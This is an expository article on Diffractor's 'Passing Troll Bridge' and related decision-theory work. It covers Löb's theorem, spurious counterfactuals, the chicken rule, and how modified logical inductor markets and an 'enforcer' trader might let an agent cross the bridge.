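# Diffractor's "Passing Troll Bridge" and whether logical uncertainty avoids spurious counterfactuals

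## The Troll Bridge problem and the proof that stops the agent

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. An agent wants to cross a river by a bridge. It could wade across instead, which is worse but safe. In the standard version, Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", for instance because its logic is unsound. An agent whose logic is sound could cross safely, yet many agents that decide by logical proof stay off the bridge because they have proved that it would explode if they crossed.

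Diffractor's *Passing Troll Bridge*, posted in February 2018 on the forum that later became the Alignment Forum, examines Demski's earlier claim that an agent would refuse to cross even if it assigned probabilities to mathematical statements instead of relying on proofs alone. Diffractor found the argument for this claim sketchy and worked through the details. The standard way of assigning such probabilities does seem vulnerable to this failure. A slightly altered one gets the agent across, given a few assumptions and one step that Diffractor thought very likely but could not prove.

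### Löb's theorem and the five-dollar bill

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, consisting of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA has theorems about what a given program outputs and about what PA itself proves. The agents in this literature are programs with access to their own source code and a full description of their environment. They choose actions by searching for PA proofs of sentences such as "if I take this action, I get that payoff".

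Let □X mean "PA proves X". Löb's theorem, as stated in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), is that whenever a system such as PA proves □X → X, it also proves X. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove □X → X for every sentence X, even though we might expect whatever PA proves to be true. Taking X to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. In the same paper, programs that can read each other's source code rely on Löb's theorem to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

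*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof, and the 10 if the search runs out. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If PA proves P, then the agent, given enough time, finds a proof and takes the 5. P is then true, because the agent gets 5 from taking the 5, and because a conditional with a false "if" part, here "it takes the 10", is true in logic. PA can itself prove that P is true if PA proves P, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the agent takes the 5 if it has enough time to find a proof.

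The claim that taking the 10-dollar bill would have yielded nothing is a spurious counterfactual, which is a provable claim about an untaken action that holds only because the agent does not take it. Thinking longer does not help. The agent never takes the 10-dollar bill, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the claim.

### Playing chicken

The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) credits to Vladimir Nesov, as reported by Vladimir Slepnev in 2011. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action. As long as PA proves only truths, PA never proves this about any action, because the agent would make the theorem false. There is therefore no proof that the agent will leave the 10-dollar bill on the table, and no spurious counterfactual can arise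 from one. Benson-Tilsen disliked the rule because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and because it is unclear whether an agent free to rewrite its code would keep the rule.

Agents that use probabilities need a similar rule. Such an agent rates an action by its expected payoff conditional on taking it, which for an action of probability 0 means dividing 0 by 0. The agent therefore takes any action whose probability is 0 or, in a broader version of the rule, below some small number epsilon. Learning agents have exploration steps. In a small fraction epsilon of rounds, they pick an action randomly or pseudorandomly, regardless of which looks best. Demski treats all of these methods as closely related because each ensures that the agent's reasoning or experience covers every action.

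Diffractor's agent takes its probabilities from a modified logical inductor that no longer strictly qualifies as one. A logical inductor is an algorithm that runs a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and its price serves as the sentence's probability, so a price of 0.7 means a belief of 70 percent. The traders are programs. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can exploit the market by making unlimited winnings while risking only a limited loss. If prices ignored a pattern that a fast program could detect, some trader could exploit it, so prices come to reflect such patterns, often well before a proof is found.

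### The proof

In the logical version of Troll Bridge, the troll acts if PA is inconsistent. The payoff for crossing is +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it is not, and the payoff for staying off the bridge is 0. (Diffractor uses a version in which the troll acts if the agent crosses on an exploration step.) Demski's agent searches for proofs about every pairing of an action with a payoff, then takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It easily proves that the payoff for staying is 0. The argument is easiest to follow for a simpler agent of the same kind, which crosses if PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10" and otherwise stays.

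Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The argument shows, within PA, that if B is provable, then B is true.

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays +10. So PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10" alongside "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".
4. There is no contradiction yet. Both conditionals would hold, emptily, for an agent that never crosses. All that follows from the pair is that PA proves the agent does not cross.
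5. But a proof is a finite string of symbols, and checking one is a finite calculation, which PA can reproduce. So PA also proves that there is a proof of "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10". Given the agent's source code, it follows that PA proves the agent crosses.
6. PA now proves that the agent crosses and that it does not. PA is inconsistent.
7. That is the troll's cue. The bridge blows up and the payoff is −10.
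8. Drop the supposition that the agent crosses. What remains is "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", which is B. Drop the supposition that PA proves B. What remains is □B → B.
9. All of this reasoning works inside PA, so PA proves □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

So the agent proves that crossing leads to disaster. If PA is consistent, there is no proof that crossing yields +10, because such a proof would make the agent cross and lead to the contradiction just described. The agent therefore doesn't cross and gets 0.

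Demski's text makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. It also goes straight from the clashing payoffs to the inconsistency. The longer route is worth taking because Löb's theorem requires a proof of □B → B that doesn't rest on any supposition, and the clashing payoffs lead to an inconsistency only if PA also proves that the agent crosses.

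### Whether the agent has made a mistake

Staying off the bridge is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof. The bridge is safe exactly when PA is consistent, and a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that the bridge is safe. Demski grants this. The objection is that the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but is instead certain that the bridge would explode. If PA is consistent, as practically every mathematician believes, the bridge would hold if the agent did cross. The agent is also reasoning as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

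A commenter, Stuart, objected that the proof depends heavily on the agent's code, and that the argument fails if the agent does something different when its search finds no proof. Demski replied that it would be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. He added that the troll can be adjusted to match the new agent, so that it again punishes crossing for whatever would count as a dumb reason in that design. With such a troll, the agent may no longer seem to control the consistency of PA, but it still uses circular reasoning to conclude that an action would be a sign of its own insanity, and rejects the action for that reason.

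Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". The Smoking Lesion is an old test case for evidential decision theory, the view that an agent should pick the action it would be best news to learn it had taken. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people want to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential reasoner refuses to smoke, because smokers more often have the lesion. Many people find this silly, since abstaining does nothing about the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion. It would make the agent cross the bridge and would separately set off the troll, so the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be evidence of inconsistency. The two cases are alike because the proof-searching agent evaluates an action by adding "I do this" to what it knows and seeing what follows, just as it would treat an observation.

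One reader disagreed that the reasoning is crazy and gave a paraphrase that sounds sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, so the bridge blows up, so I had better not cross. Demski accepted the paraphrase and conceded that its fault is not obvious, but answered with a chess example. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger, but then reasons that only bad players endanger their queens and that bad players bungle four-move checkmates, so the move must be a mistake. The player should instead work out what the move leads to before deciding that only a bad player would make it.

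When the reader pressed the point, Demski partly conceded it. If a move looks bad on independent grounds, it can be reasonable to expect more bad moves after it. Demski still rejected the circular argument that the move looks bad only because bad moves would follow, and that they would follow only because it looks bad. It is hard to settle whether the proof-searching agent reasons this way, and Demski could imagine agreeing with the reader. That agent does have an independent reason for caution, since it can never prove the bridge safe. An agent that can take a calculated risk lacks that reason, and Demski preferred to base the argument on that kind of agent.

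### Where the problem came from

The mathematical results predate the troll story. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks, without being sure, that the story came from Tsvi (presumably Tsvi Benson-Tilsen). Eisenstat was trying to refute a conjecture that Scott Garrabrant had put forward at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garrabrant proposed using proof length to judge which "if" statements about untaken actions deserve belief. If the shortest proof that an action leads to some outcome is much shorter than the shortest proof that it does not, then, according to the conjecture, the outcome is what would have happened had the action been taken.

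Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example without a bridge. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not; action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10 and otherwise takes action 2, and in fact it takes action 2. Eisenstat showed that PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" and does not prove the opposite. The proof uses Gödel's theorem, whereas Demski's uses Löb's. PA plus the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and gets something other than 0 proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Garrabrant's test therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. The intuitive answer is 10, and even someone unsure between 10 and 0 should be surprised that the test gives 0 with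 certainty.

A second version of the example tests the conjecture directly, because both conditionals have proofs. In this version, the agent searches only for proofs of length at most n. "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" is provable in PA by tracing the agent's computation, which shows that it takes action 2 and so makes the conditional vacuously true. Any such proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that the agent gets 0 if it takes action 1 grows only with the logarithm of n. The wrong answer therefore has the shorter proof, and increasing n makes the gap as large as one likes. A later post, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, proposes measuring the length of proofs from a set of assumptions that includes the consistency of PA. This handles the example correctly, but Eisenstat found a counterexample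 to that version too.

Eisenstat also argued that the proof runs backward from effect to cause. It starts from the assumption that the agent takes action 1 and concludes that the agent's search, which causes the action, must have succeeded. This is valid logic, but it is the wrong way to ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. In a causal diagram, one asks that question by cutting the links between the action and its causes, so that the change spreads only to the action's effects. Eisenstat said that nobody yet had a good equivalent of that cut for logical facts.

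The stripped-down agent has no separate chicken clause, but it still plays chicken. If PA proved that the agent would not cross, PA would also prove, vacuously, that crossing yields +10, and the agent would cross. Benson-Tilsen showed that for one class of simple proof-searching agents, a search order that amounts to playing chicken is the only one that guarantees the best action. The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof about the 10-dollar bill, but it does so by making the agent act in exactly the case where PA is inconsistent, which is the case the troll punishes. Demski calls this a catch-22. Dropping the rule would let the spurious proofs back in, and they are much more common than trolls. Demski saw two ways to respond: find an entirely different account of logical counterfactuals, or accept that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to this kind of argument.

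## Why uncertainty about logic is not enough

The proof-searching agent can never prove the bridge safe, but an agent that works with probabilities can judge that PA is probably consistent and accept a small risk. If a safe crossing is worth +10 and an explosion −10, the agent should cross whenever it thinks the bridge is more likely than not to hold. If an explosion were worth only −0.000001, a one-in-ten-million chance of a safe crossing would be about enough to justify crossing.

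A logical inductor that learns from PA's theorems has roughly the beliefs that this hope requires. For any computable limit on proof length, however fast it grows, the inductor comes to believe that PA has no proof of a contradiction within that limit. But its probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor disprove its own consistency.

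### Weighing the odds

Demski's 2019 post includes a probabilistic version of Troll Bridge that shows this hope is mistaken. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes. At first Demski also assumes the agent is logically omniscient, so it does this for every theorem at once. The agent follows the chicken rule, taking any action to which it gives probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they tie.

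The troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that it assigned probability 0 to crossing. Such an agent was certain it would not cross and then crossed, so something is wrong with its beliefs. The proof again concerns the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves this sentence, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's code allows two explanations. Either crossing had the higher expected payoff, or the agent gave crossing probability 0.
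3. The agent is certain of everything PA proves. If it gave crossing any positive probability, it expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so crossing did not have the higher expected payoff.
4. The agent therefore gave crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. So if the sentence is provable, it is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence.

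The agent is now certain that crossing yields −10, so it stays. Changing −10 to −0.000001 makes no difference, because each step requires only that an explosion be worse than staying. The agent stays even if it thinks its logic is probably sound. Suppose it assigns a 1 percent probability to crossing for the bad reason. It is certain that it will not cross for any other reason, so the probability of an explosion given that it crosses is 100 percent. The agent uses this conditional probability to calculate the expected value of crossing.

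The tie-breaking rule matters little, because the troll can again be adjusted to match the agent. If the agent crosses in a tie, the troll punishes those crossings too, and the same proof still works.

### Agents that have not seen every proof

Readers of the 2019 post asked whether its argument still holds without assuming logical omniscience, which real agents lack. Demski replied that it does, because if the Löbian proof exists and an uncertain agent sees it, the agent becomes certain of the conclusion. One reader objected that an agent unsure about logic does not need a proof to cross, because it could rely on a rule of thumb that gives crossing a 99 percent chance of success. Demski responded by adding to the post a version of the argument for agents that weigh probabilities and more hints about how the argument carries over to agents that are unsure about logic.

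A later comment raised a harder problem about what "provable" means in step 1. If it means provable in PA, step 3 fails, since the agent may not have found the proof and may still expect crossing to go well. If it means provable by the agent's own search, step 3 works, but the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not apply, because a limited search can prove only finitely many things. Demski chose the second meaning and replied that, given some extra assumptions, a limited theorem prover can still carry out a version of Löb's argument about itself. He conceded that there is no general guarantee that a limited search will find the right proof.

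The result he had in mind is in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose a proof system can show, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then, under certain conditions on how the system encodes proofs, it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. For Troll Bridge, k would measure the agent's capacity to search, and p(k) would be the claim that an agent with that capacity gets blown up if it crosses. An agent with a small capacity might escape, but more capacity would eventually let it find the proof.

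Critch applied the theorem to programs that cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Demski did not check whether its conditions hold for the bridge. The size of the threshold is also unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of a sentence might need, given a k-symbol proof that the sentence is true if it is provable. The same problem asks mathematicians to verify that a specific proof system meets one of the conditions of Critch's theorem. Demski's reply is therefore a good reason to expect trouble for limited agents, but it does not show how soon the trouble would come.

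### When the troll punishes exploration

A learning agent can't discover that the bridge is safe by occasionally crossing at random. A random crossing is also a crossing for a dumb reason, and in the exploration version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses on an exploration step. In Diffractor's setup, the agent faces the problem repeatedly and gets 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion.

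Suppose the agent explores on a fraction epsilon = 0.02 of rounds, and half of these exploration steps go to each action. In 10,000 rounds it explores about 200 times, crossing on about 100 of those rounds and staying on the rest. If the agent otherwise refuses to cross, it sees only those 100 crossings, all of which end in an explosion. Its average payoff from crossing is 0, below the 0.5 it gets for staying, so it keeps refusing. If the agent otherwise crosses, it sees the same 100 explosions but also 9,800 safe crossings. Its average payoff from crossing is about 0.99, so it keeps crossing.

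Each agent's belief leads it to act in ways that produce evidence for that belief. The crossing agent averages 0.985 per round, about twice the refusing agent's 0.495, but the refusing agent never finds this out. If it deliberately crossed on slightly more than 1 percent of its ordinary rounds, crossing would average more than 0.5 in its record. It has no reason to do so, because crossing looks worse on every ordinary round.

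So far, the agent's prior (the beliefs it starts with) seems to determine whether it crosses the bridge. Demski accepts this for an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from payoffs without reasoning about proofs. Such an agent will cross forever if it starts out optimistic enough.

### The optimist that finds a proof

Demski had argued in December 2017 that optimism would not last for an agent that does reason about proofs. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) examined an agent that decides in two stages. On round n, it first runs a logical inductor for a short time f(n), such as the logarithm of n. It uses these early beliefs to choose a policy, a program that takes the inductor's later, better-informed beliefs and outputs an action. The agent thus decides how to respond to information before it has that information. This helps in several well-known decision problems,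 but the method did not seem to solve some others, including Troll Bridge.

Demski used payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 in place of 1, 0.5 and 0. His sketch supposes that, by stage f(n), the inductor has a proof that crossing on round n pays 0. If the agent crosses on that round anyway, it was either exploring or following its chosen policy. But if n is large enough, the early beliefs are close to consistent on such matters, so the agent would have used the proof and chosen a policy that stays. It must therefore have been exploring, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0. So a proof that crossing pays 0 would make that claim true. The agent can work through this reasoning itself, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove that crossing pays 0 whenever n is large enough. From then on the agent crosses only on exploration steps.

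Slowing down the first stage does not help. If f(n) grows very slowly, the agent chooses its policies without knowing the proof for longer, but it eventually finds the proof as long as f(n) keeps growing. In the 2019 post, Demski made the same claim about a simpler agent that follows a logical inductor directly and explores at rate epsilon. Such an agent might cross safely for a very long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

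The evidence for this claim was thin. Demski wrote in 2017 that he had not checked the sketch in detail, and he credited the ideas mainly to "Sam", presumably Sam Eisenstat. The 2019 post states the result for the logical inductor but omits the proof, which Demski called a little more complicated than the other proofs.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the earlier paper on programs that cooperate using Löb's theorem, doubted the argument as soon as it appeared. In a comment on the 2017 post, he warned that one has to be very careful with Löb's theorem and with the phrase "sufficiently large". He suggested considering what happens when a trader with 90 percent of the market's initial wealth really wants the agent to cross and tries to make that happen.

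The weakest step in the sketch is the one where the agent finds a proof and therefore stops crossing. A logical inductor's beliefs are market prices, and a rich enough trader might keep betting on the bridge and hold the price up despite the proof. Demski replied that the proof would clearly wipe out this trader immediately in a version of logical induction where a sentence's price jumps to 1 as soon as it is proved. He said he would be surprised if the result were very different in a version that comes to believe proved sentences quickly but not immediately. However, he could see how the difference might block the proof, and he thought someone should check.

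### The loophole in the budget filter

Diffractor checked each kind of market separately. If prices jump to 1 when a sentence is proved, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross, as Demski had said. In the standard algorithm, where prices come from trading alone, a loophole lets a very small trader overwhelm a rich one once a proof appears. Diffractor had expected the rich trader to have a chance.

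The loophole lies in the budget filter, the part of the algorithm that keeps each trader from losing more than a set amount. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, describes the filter as limiting a trader's possible losses "without affecting" its possible wins. It works by looking at every possible world, which here means every way of assigning true or false to the sentences that fits what has been proved so far. For each world W, let L(W) be the amount that today's trade would lose in that world. Let M(W) be the money the trader would have there, which is its budget plus the gains or losses from its past trades. The filter multiplies the whole trade by

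the smallest value, over all possible worlds W, of 1 / max(1, L(W) / M(W)).

If in every possible world the trade would lose no more than the trader has, this factor is 1 and the trade goes through unchanged. If in some world it would lose five times what the trader has, the filter cuts it to a fifth of its size or less. A trader that has already used up its budget in some possible world cannot trade again.

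Consider a trader with a budget of 10 and no past trades. It orders a million shares in a sentence priced at 0.60, for a total of 600,000. As long as the sentence is unproved, there is a possible world in which it is false and the trader loses all 600,000, so the filter scales the order by 10/600,000, to about 17 shares costing 10 in all. Now suppose that a proof of the sentence appears while the price is still 0.60. The sentence is true in every remaining world, so each share is sure to gain 0.40 and the whole order 400,000. The filter limits only possible losses, not the purchase price, so the full order goes through even though the trader could never have paid for it.

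The algorithm also gives each trader a fixed weight, which may be tiny for a small trader. If its weight is one trillionth, an order for a million shares has almost no effect on the market. But its orders can be as large as it can write down, and Diffractor noted that the largest number a trader can name grows double-exponentially with the number of days. Squaring 2 ten times in a row, for example, gives a number with 309 digits. Eventually the small trader's orders outweigh everything the rich trader can do. Meanwhile, the rich trader is betting against a proved sentence, so it loses money in every possible world, and its own filter scales down its bets.

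This supplies the step that Löb's theorem needs. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses on this round, the payoff is 0", and suppose a proof of X appears. The proof refutes the sentence "the agent crosses and gets 1", so a small trader can sell as many shares in that sentence as it likes without risk. The agent's expected payoff from crossing is the price of "the agent crosses and gets 1" divided by the price of "the agent crosses". With epsilon at 0.02 and exploration steps that the market cannot predict, the price of "the agent crosses" stays at about 0.01 or higher. If the agent crosses only when exploring, the small trader needs to push the other price below about 0.005 to make crossing look worse than staying. The agent then crosses only on exploration steps, and those crossings pay 0, so the proof of X has made X true.

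So the answer to Christiano's question is that even 90 percent of the wealth may not be enough, because wealth does not limit what other traders can bet on a proved sentence. Diffractor writes only that the loophole "appears to allow" the standard inductor to end up failing at the bridge. The argument explains how the crucial step could hold, but it does not fully prove that every standard logical inductor stops crossing.

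### A rich trader and the 10-dollar bill

The loophole is also relevant to an earlier argument about choosing between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considered an agent that consults a logical inductor and takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. The payoff is a tenth of the bill's value, so 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10. He argued that there is a logical inductor with which the agent ends up always taking the 5.

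In his example, a single trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that are called off if a stated condition is false. Traders can build these from ordinary shares. To bet at a price of 0.7 that the payoff will be high if the agent takes the 10, a trader buys one share in "the agent takes the 10 and the payoff is high" and sells 0.7 of a share in "the agent takes the 10". If the agent takes the 5, both sentences are false and neither side owes anything.

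The rich trader uses such contracts to hold the expected payoff of taking the 5 near 0.5, which is accurate, and that of taking the 10 near 0, which is false. The false estimate is a spurious counterfactual produced by betting instead of by proof. The agent takes the 5. The trader loses nothing on the accurate bets, and the false ones are called off because the agent never takes the 10, so the trader keeps its money and does the same in the next round.

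Garrabrant noted that exploration steps repair this example. They force the agent to take the 10 occasionally, so the false bets lose money and the agent eventually takes the 10 on all but a small fraction of rounds. He also warned that taking an action because it looks best may have very different consequences from taking it because an exploration step forced it, a difference the troll exploits.

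In a comment on that post, Eisenstat pointed out another fix. A logical inductor handles this version of the problem correctly if it keeps its beliefs consistent under the basic rules of logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved. The claim "if the agent takes the 10, the payoff is 1" follows directly from the definition of the payoff, so the rich trader cannot override it. But Eisenstat added that the example was meant to illustrate harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove the consequences of its actions and has to learn from experience.

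Diffractor's loophole implies that the standard algorithm already behaves much like Eisenstat's repaired one. When a proof appears that taking the 10 pays 1, a small trader can bet on it without limit, outweigh the rich trader and get the agent to take the 10. Diffractor concluded that the argument for different logical inductors settling on different bills was invalid. But the same mechanism lets any proof about an action influence the agent, even a spurious one, so logical inductors might also have the spurious counterfactuals found in proof-searching agents. Diffractor strongly suspected that changing the order in which proofs appear could make any given logical inductor settle on either bill.

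## Diffractor's altered market and the trader that keeps the agent crossing

In the standard market, a rich trader may fail to keep the agent crossing the bridge, because a proof lets every opposing trader bet without limit. Diffractor limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day, even when the trade carries no risk, and adds a trader rich enough to keep crossing attractive under that limit.

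### A limit on shares

The standard budget filter compares what a trade might lose with what the trader has. Diffractor's filter looks at the size of the trade instead. Let N be the number of shares in today's trade, counting both purchases and sales, and let M(W) again be the trader's money in a possible world W. The filter multiplies the whole trade by

the smallest value, over all possible worlds W, of 1 / max(1, N / M(W)).

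*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the standard algorithm, calls N the magnitude of the trade. A share is worth between 0 and 1, so a trade can never win or lose more than its magnitude.

The standard filter calculates M(W) from the trades as the trader ordered them, and permanently bars the trader once those orders would have lost the whole budget in some possible world. Diffractor's filter instead calculates M(W) from the trades after scaling, so a trader that orders too much gets a smaller trade and stays in the market.

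The trader from the earlier example has a budget of 10 and orders a million shares at 0.60. The new filter multiplies the order by 10/1,000,000, which leaves 10 shares. A proof of the sentence doesn't change this multiplier, because the order and the budget stay the same. The trader gains 4 on its 10 shares and can buy 14 the next day. If the price stayed at 0.60, its wealth would grow by 40 percent a day, and it would need 35 days to be able to place the full order. Under the standard filter, it could place that order on the day the proof appeared.

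This weakens the step that Löb's theorem needs. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses on this round, the payoff is 0". When a reader later asked for a plain explanation, Diffractor replied that in the altered market the agent might see a proof of D and still disbelieve it. The Löbian argument then lacks its starting premise, and the proof of D does not appear in the first place.

### The enforcer

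The limit on shares lets a rich trader hold out against a proof, but Diffractor still needs a trader that uses its wealth to get the agent across the bridge. This trader, the enforcer, has a starting budget X, which the designer sets in advance to be much larger than anything the other traders can amass.

The enforcer buys conditional contracts like those Garrabrant's rich trader used on the 10-dollar bill. Each is a bet that the payoff will be 1 if the agent crosses, and its price q is the market's expected payoff from crossing. The enforcer gains 1 − q if the agent crosses safely and loses q if the bridge explodes.

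Diffractor's formula is a little more general. On day n it splits the range of payoffs into n steps, with separate bets on "the payoff is above 0", "the payoff is above 1/n" and so on, because a logical inductor calculates an expected payoff by averaging the prices of such sentences. If the agent crosses, each of these sentences is true exactly when the payoff is 1. The formula also divides by at least epsilon when calculating q, even if the price of "the agent crosses" is lower.

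The enforcer buys nothing while q is 0.51 or more. Below 0.51 it buys more as q falls, and by 0.505 it commits everything it can. At 0.5075, for example, its order is half the full size. Prices depend on what traders order, and orders depend on prices, so Garrabrant and colleagues can guarantee that suitable prices exist only if every trader's orders change continuously as prices change. The enforcer's order grows gradually because a jump from no order to a full order at 0.51 would break that condition.

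As long as the other traders cannot exhaust the enforcer, the expected payoff from crossing stays above 0.505. Staying yields 0.5, and the market learns this, so from some day onward its estimate for staying remains within 0.005 of 0.5. The enforcer starts trading on that "awakening day". After that, crossing always looks better, so the agent crosses on every round except when an exploration step makes it stay. Diffractor assumes that a suitable day exists, and does not consider whether the enforcer's own trades could disturb the market's estimate for staying once they begin.

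### How much the other traders can bet

The enforcer can only buy contracts that other traders sell. Diffractor combines all the other traders, with fixed weights, into a single supertrader. At the prices the algorithm chooses, purchases and sales almost exactly cancel, so the enforcer's trade is about as large as the supertrader's. To push q down to 0.505, the supertrader must be able to trade at least as many shares as the enforcer can.

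Diffractor therefore gives each side a score, the largest number of shares it could trade that day. The enforcer's score is X plus its winnings so far in the possible world that is worst for it. Diffractor's Lemma 1 shows that the supertrader's score is at most 7 minus the enforcer's winnings so far in the possible world that is best for the enforcer.

1. The algorithm runs a separate copy of each trader for every budget 1, 2, 3 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The altered filter stops a copy from trading more shares than its budget plus its worst-case winnings. The weighted average of the budgets is 2. So a trader's largest trade is at most 2 plus the weighted worst-case winnings of its copies.
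2. The algorithm sets prices so that, in any world, all the traders together gain at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. Their combined winnings never exceed 1. In the altered market, this limit covers the enforcer and the supertrader together.
3. Take the possible world in which the enforcer has won the most, and call its winnings there G. In that world, the other traders have won at most 1 − G between them.
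4. Some of those traders may have lost money to the others. But no copy can lose more than its budget, and the traders' weights add up to at most 1, so the losers have lost at most 2 in total. The winners have therefore won at most 3 − G.
5. By step 1, the winners can trade at most (3 − G) + 2 shares, and the losers at most 2. The total is 7 − G.

Step 5 could use the tighter bound 5 − G by counting the average budget of 2 once instead of twice, because winners and losers share a total weight of 1. The argument works with either bound.

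Lemma 1 covers winnings from every source. A trader can still get rich by betting on newly proved theorems, but its gains come from other traders inside the supertrader. The supertrader's score can rise above 7 only if the enforcer loses money.

### The odds on each bet

Suppose that epsilon is 0.02 and the enforcer buys one contract at its highest price, 0.51. With probability 0.98 the round is an ordinary one. The agent crosses safely, and the enforcer gains 0.49. With probability 0.01 the agent explores by crossing, the bridge explodes, and the enforcer loses 0.51. With probability 0.01 the agent explores by staying, and the contract is void. On average the enforcer gains

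0.98 × 0.49 − 0.01 × 0.51 ≈ 0.475

per contract, and the supertrader loses the same amount. Diffractor's post puts the gain from a safe crossing at 0.495, which is correct for a contract bought at 0.505 but slightly too high at 0.51. The correction does not affect the sign. At a price of 0.51, the bet favors the enforcer for any epsilon below about 0.65.

The supertrader thus has to accept about half a dollar for something that almost always turns out to be worth a dollar. If several explosions came early, it might still win enough to overtake the enforcer, push q down and stop the agent from crossing. Diffractor compared this to "gambler's ruin", a group of results about gamblers who go broke when they keep playing at bad odds. Diffractor was "extremely confident" of a similar result, that a gambler who plays at bad odds against a sufficiently richer opponent will very probably never become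 as rich as the opponent. Diffractor does not prove this or identify a theorem that implies it.

The following calculation, which is not in Diffractor's post, covers the simplest case, where every bet settles before the next one begins. It treats the bound in Lemma 1 as the supertrader's actual score, which starts at 7. The score never becomes negative, because the supertrader cannot sell more contracts than its score and loses less than 0.50 on each. While the enforcer is ahead, no round raises the score on average, so the score is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level.

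Whatever one side wins, the other loses, so the two scores always add up to X + 7. The supertrader catches up only if it reaches half of that total. The probability that this ever happens is therefore at most

7 / ((X + 7)/2) = 14 / (X + 7).

With X at 1,393, the bound is 1 percent, and increasing X can make it arbitrarily small. The true probability is far lower, because each bet has only a 1 percent chance of winning and the supertrader needs many wins. Each win raises its score by at most 51 percent, so it needs at least 12 wins to get from 7 to 700.

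The calculation above does not cover the effect of bets that stay open for a long time. Until it settles, a contract bought at 0.51 lowers the enforcer's score by 0.51, the amount the enforcer might lose, and the supertrader's score by 0.49 (the post has 0.505). A backlog of open bets therefore lowers the enforcer's score slightly more than the supertrader's.

### What the argument takes for granted

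Diffractor concluded that, for a large enough X, the agent will very probably cross forever after the awakening day, except on exploration steps. This conclusion rests on the gambler's ruin conjecture and several other assumptions.

One assumption is that the results reported from past rounds are not biased against crossing. The market settles a bet when it finds a proof of what happened on that round. If proofs of explosions arrived promptly but proofs of safe crossings arrived only on rare days, the enforcer would take its losses at once and wait a long time for its gains. Diffractor assumed that, among the rounds whose results come in, at most a fraction epsilon/2 are explosions. The easiest way to ensure this is to let the market observe the payoff directly after each round.

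Diffractor also treated the exploration steps as truly random, although they come from a fixed computation. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom if no rule that the market can express selects a subsequence with a different long-run frequency. This definition allows a cluster of explosions soon after the awakening day, which could ruin the enforcer. For any particular exploration sequence, the enforcer either survives or does not, so Diffractor put "probability" in quotation marks when stating the result.

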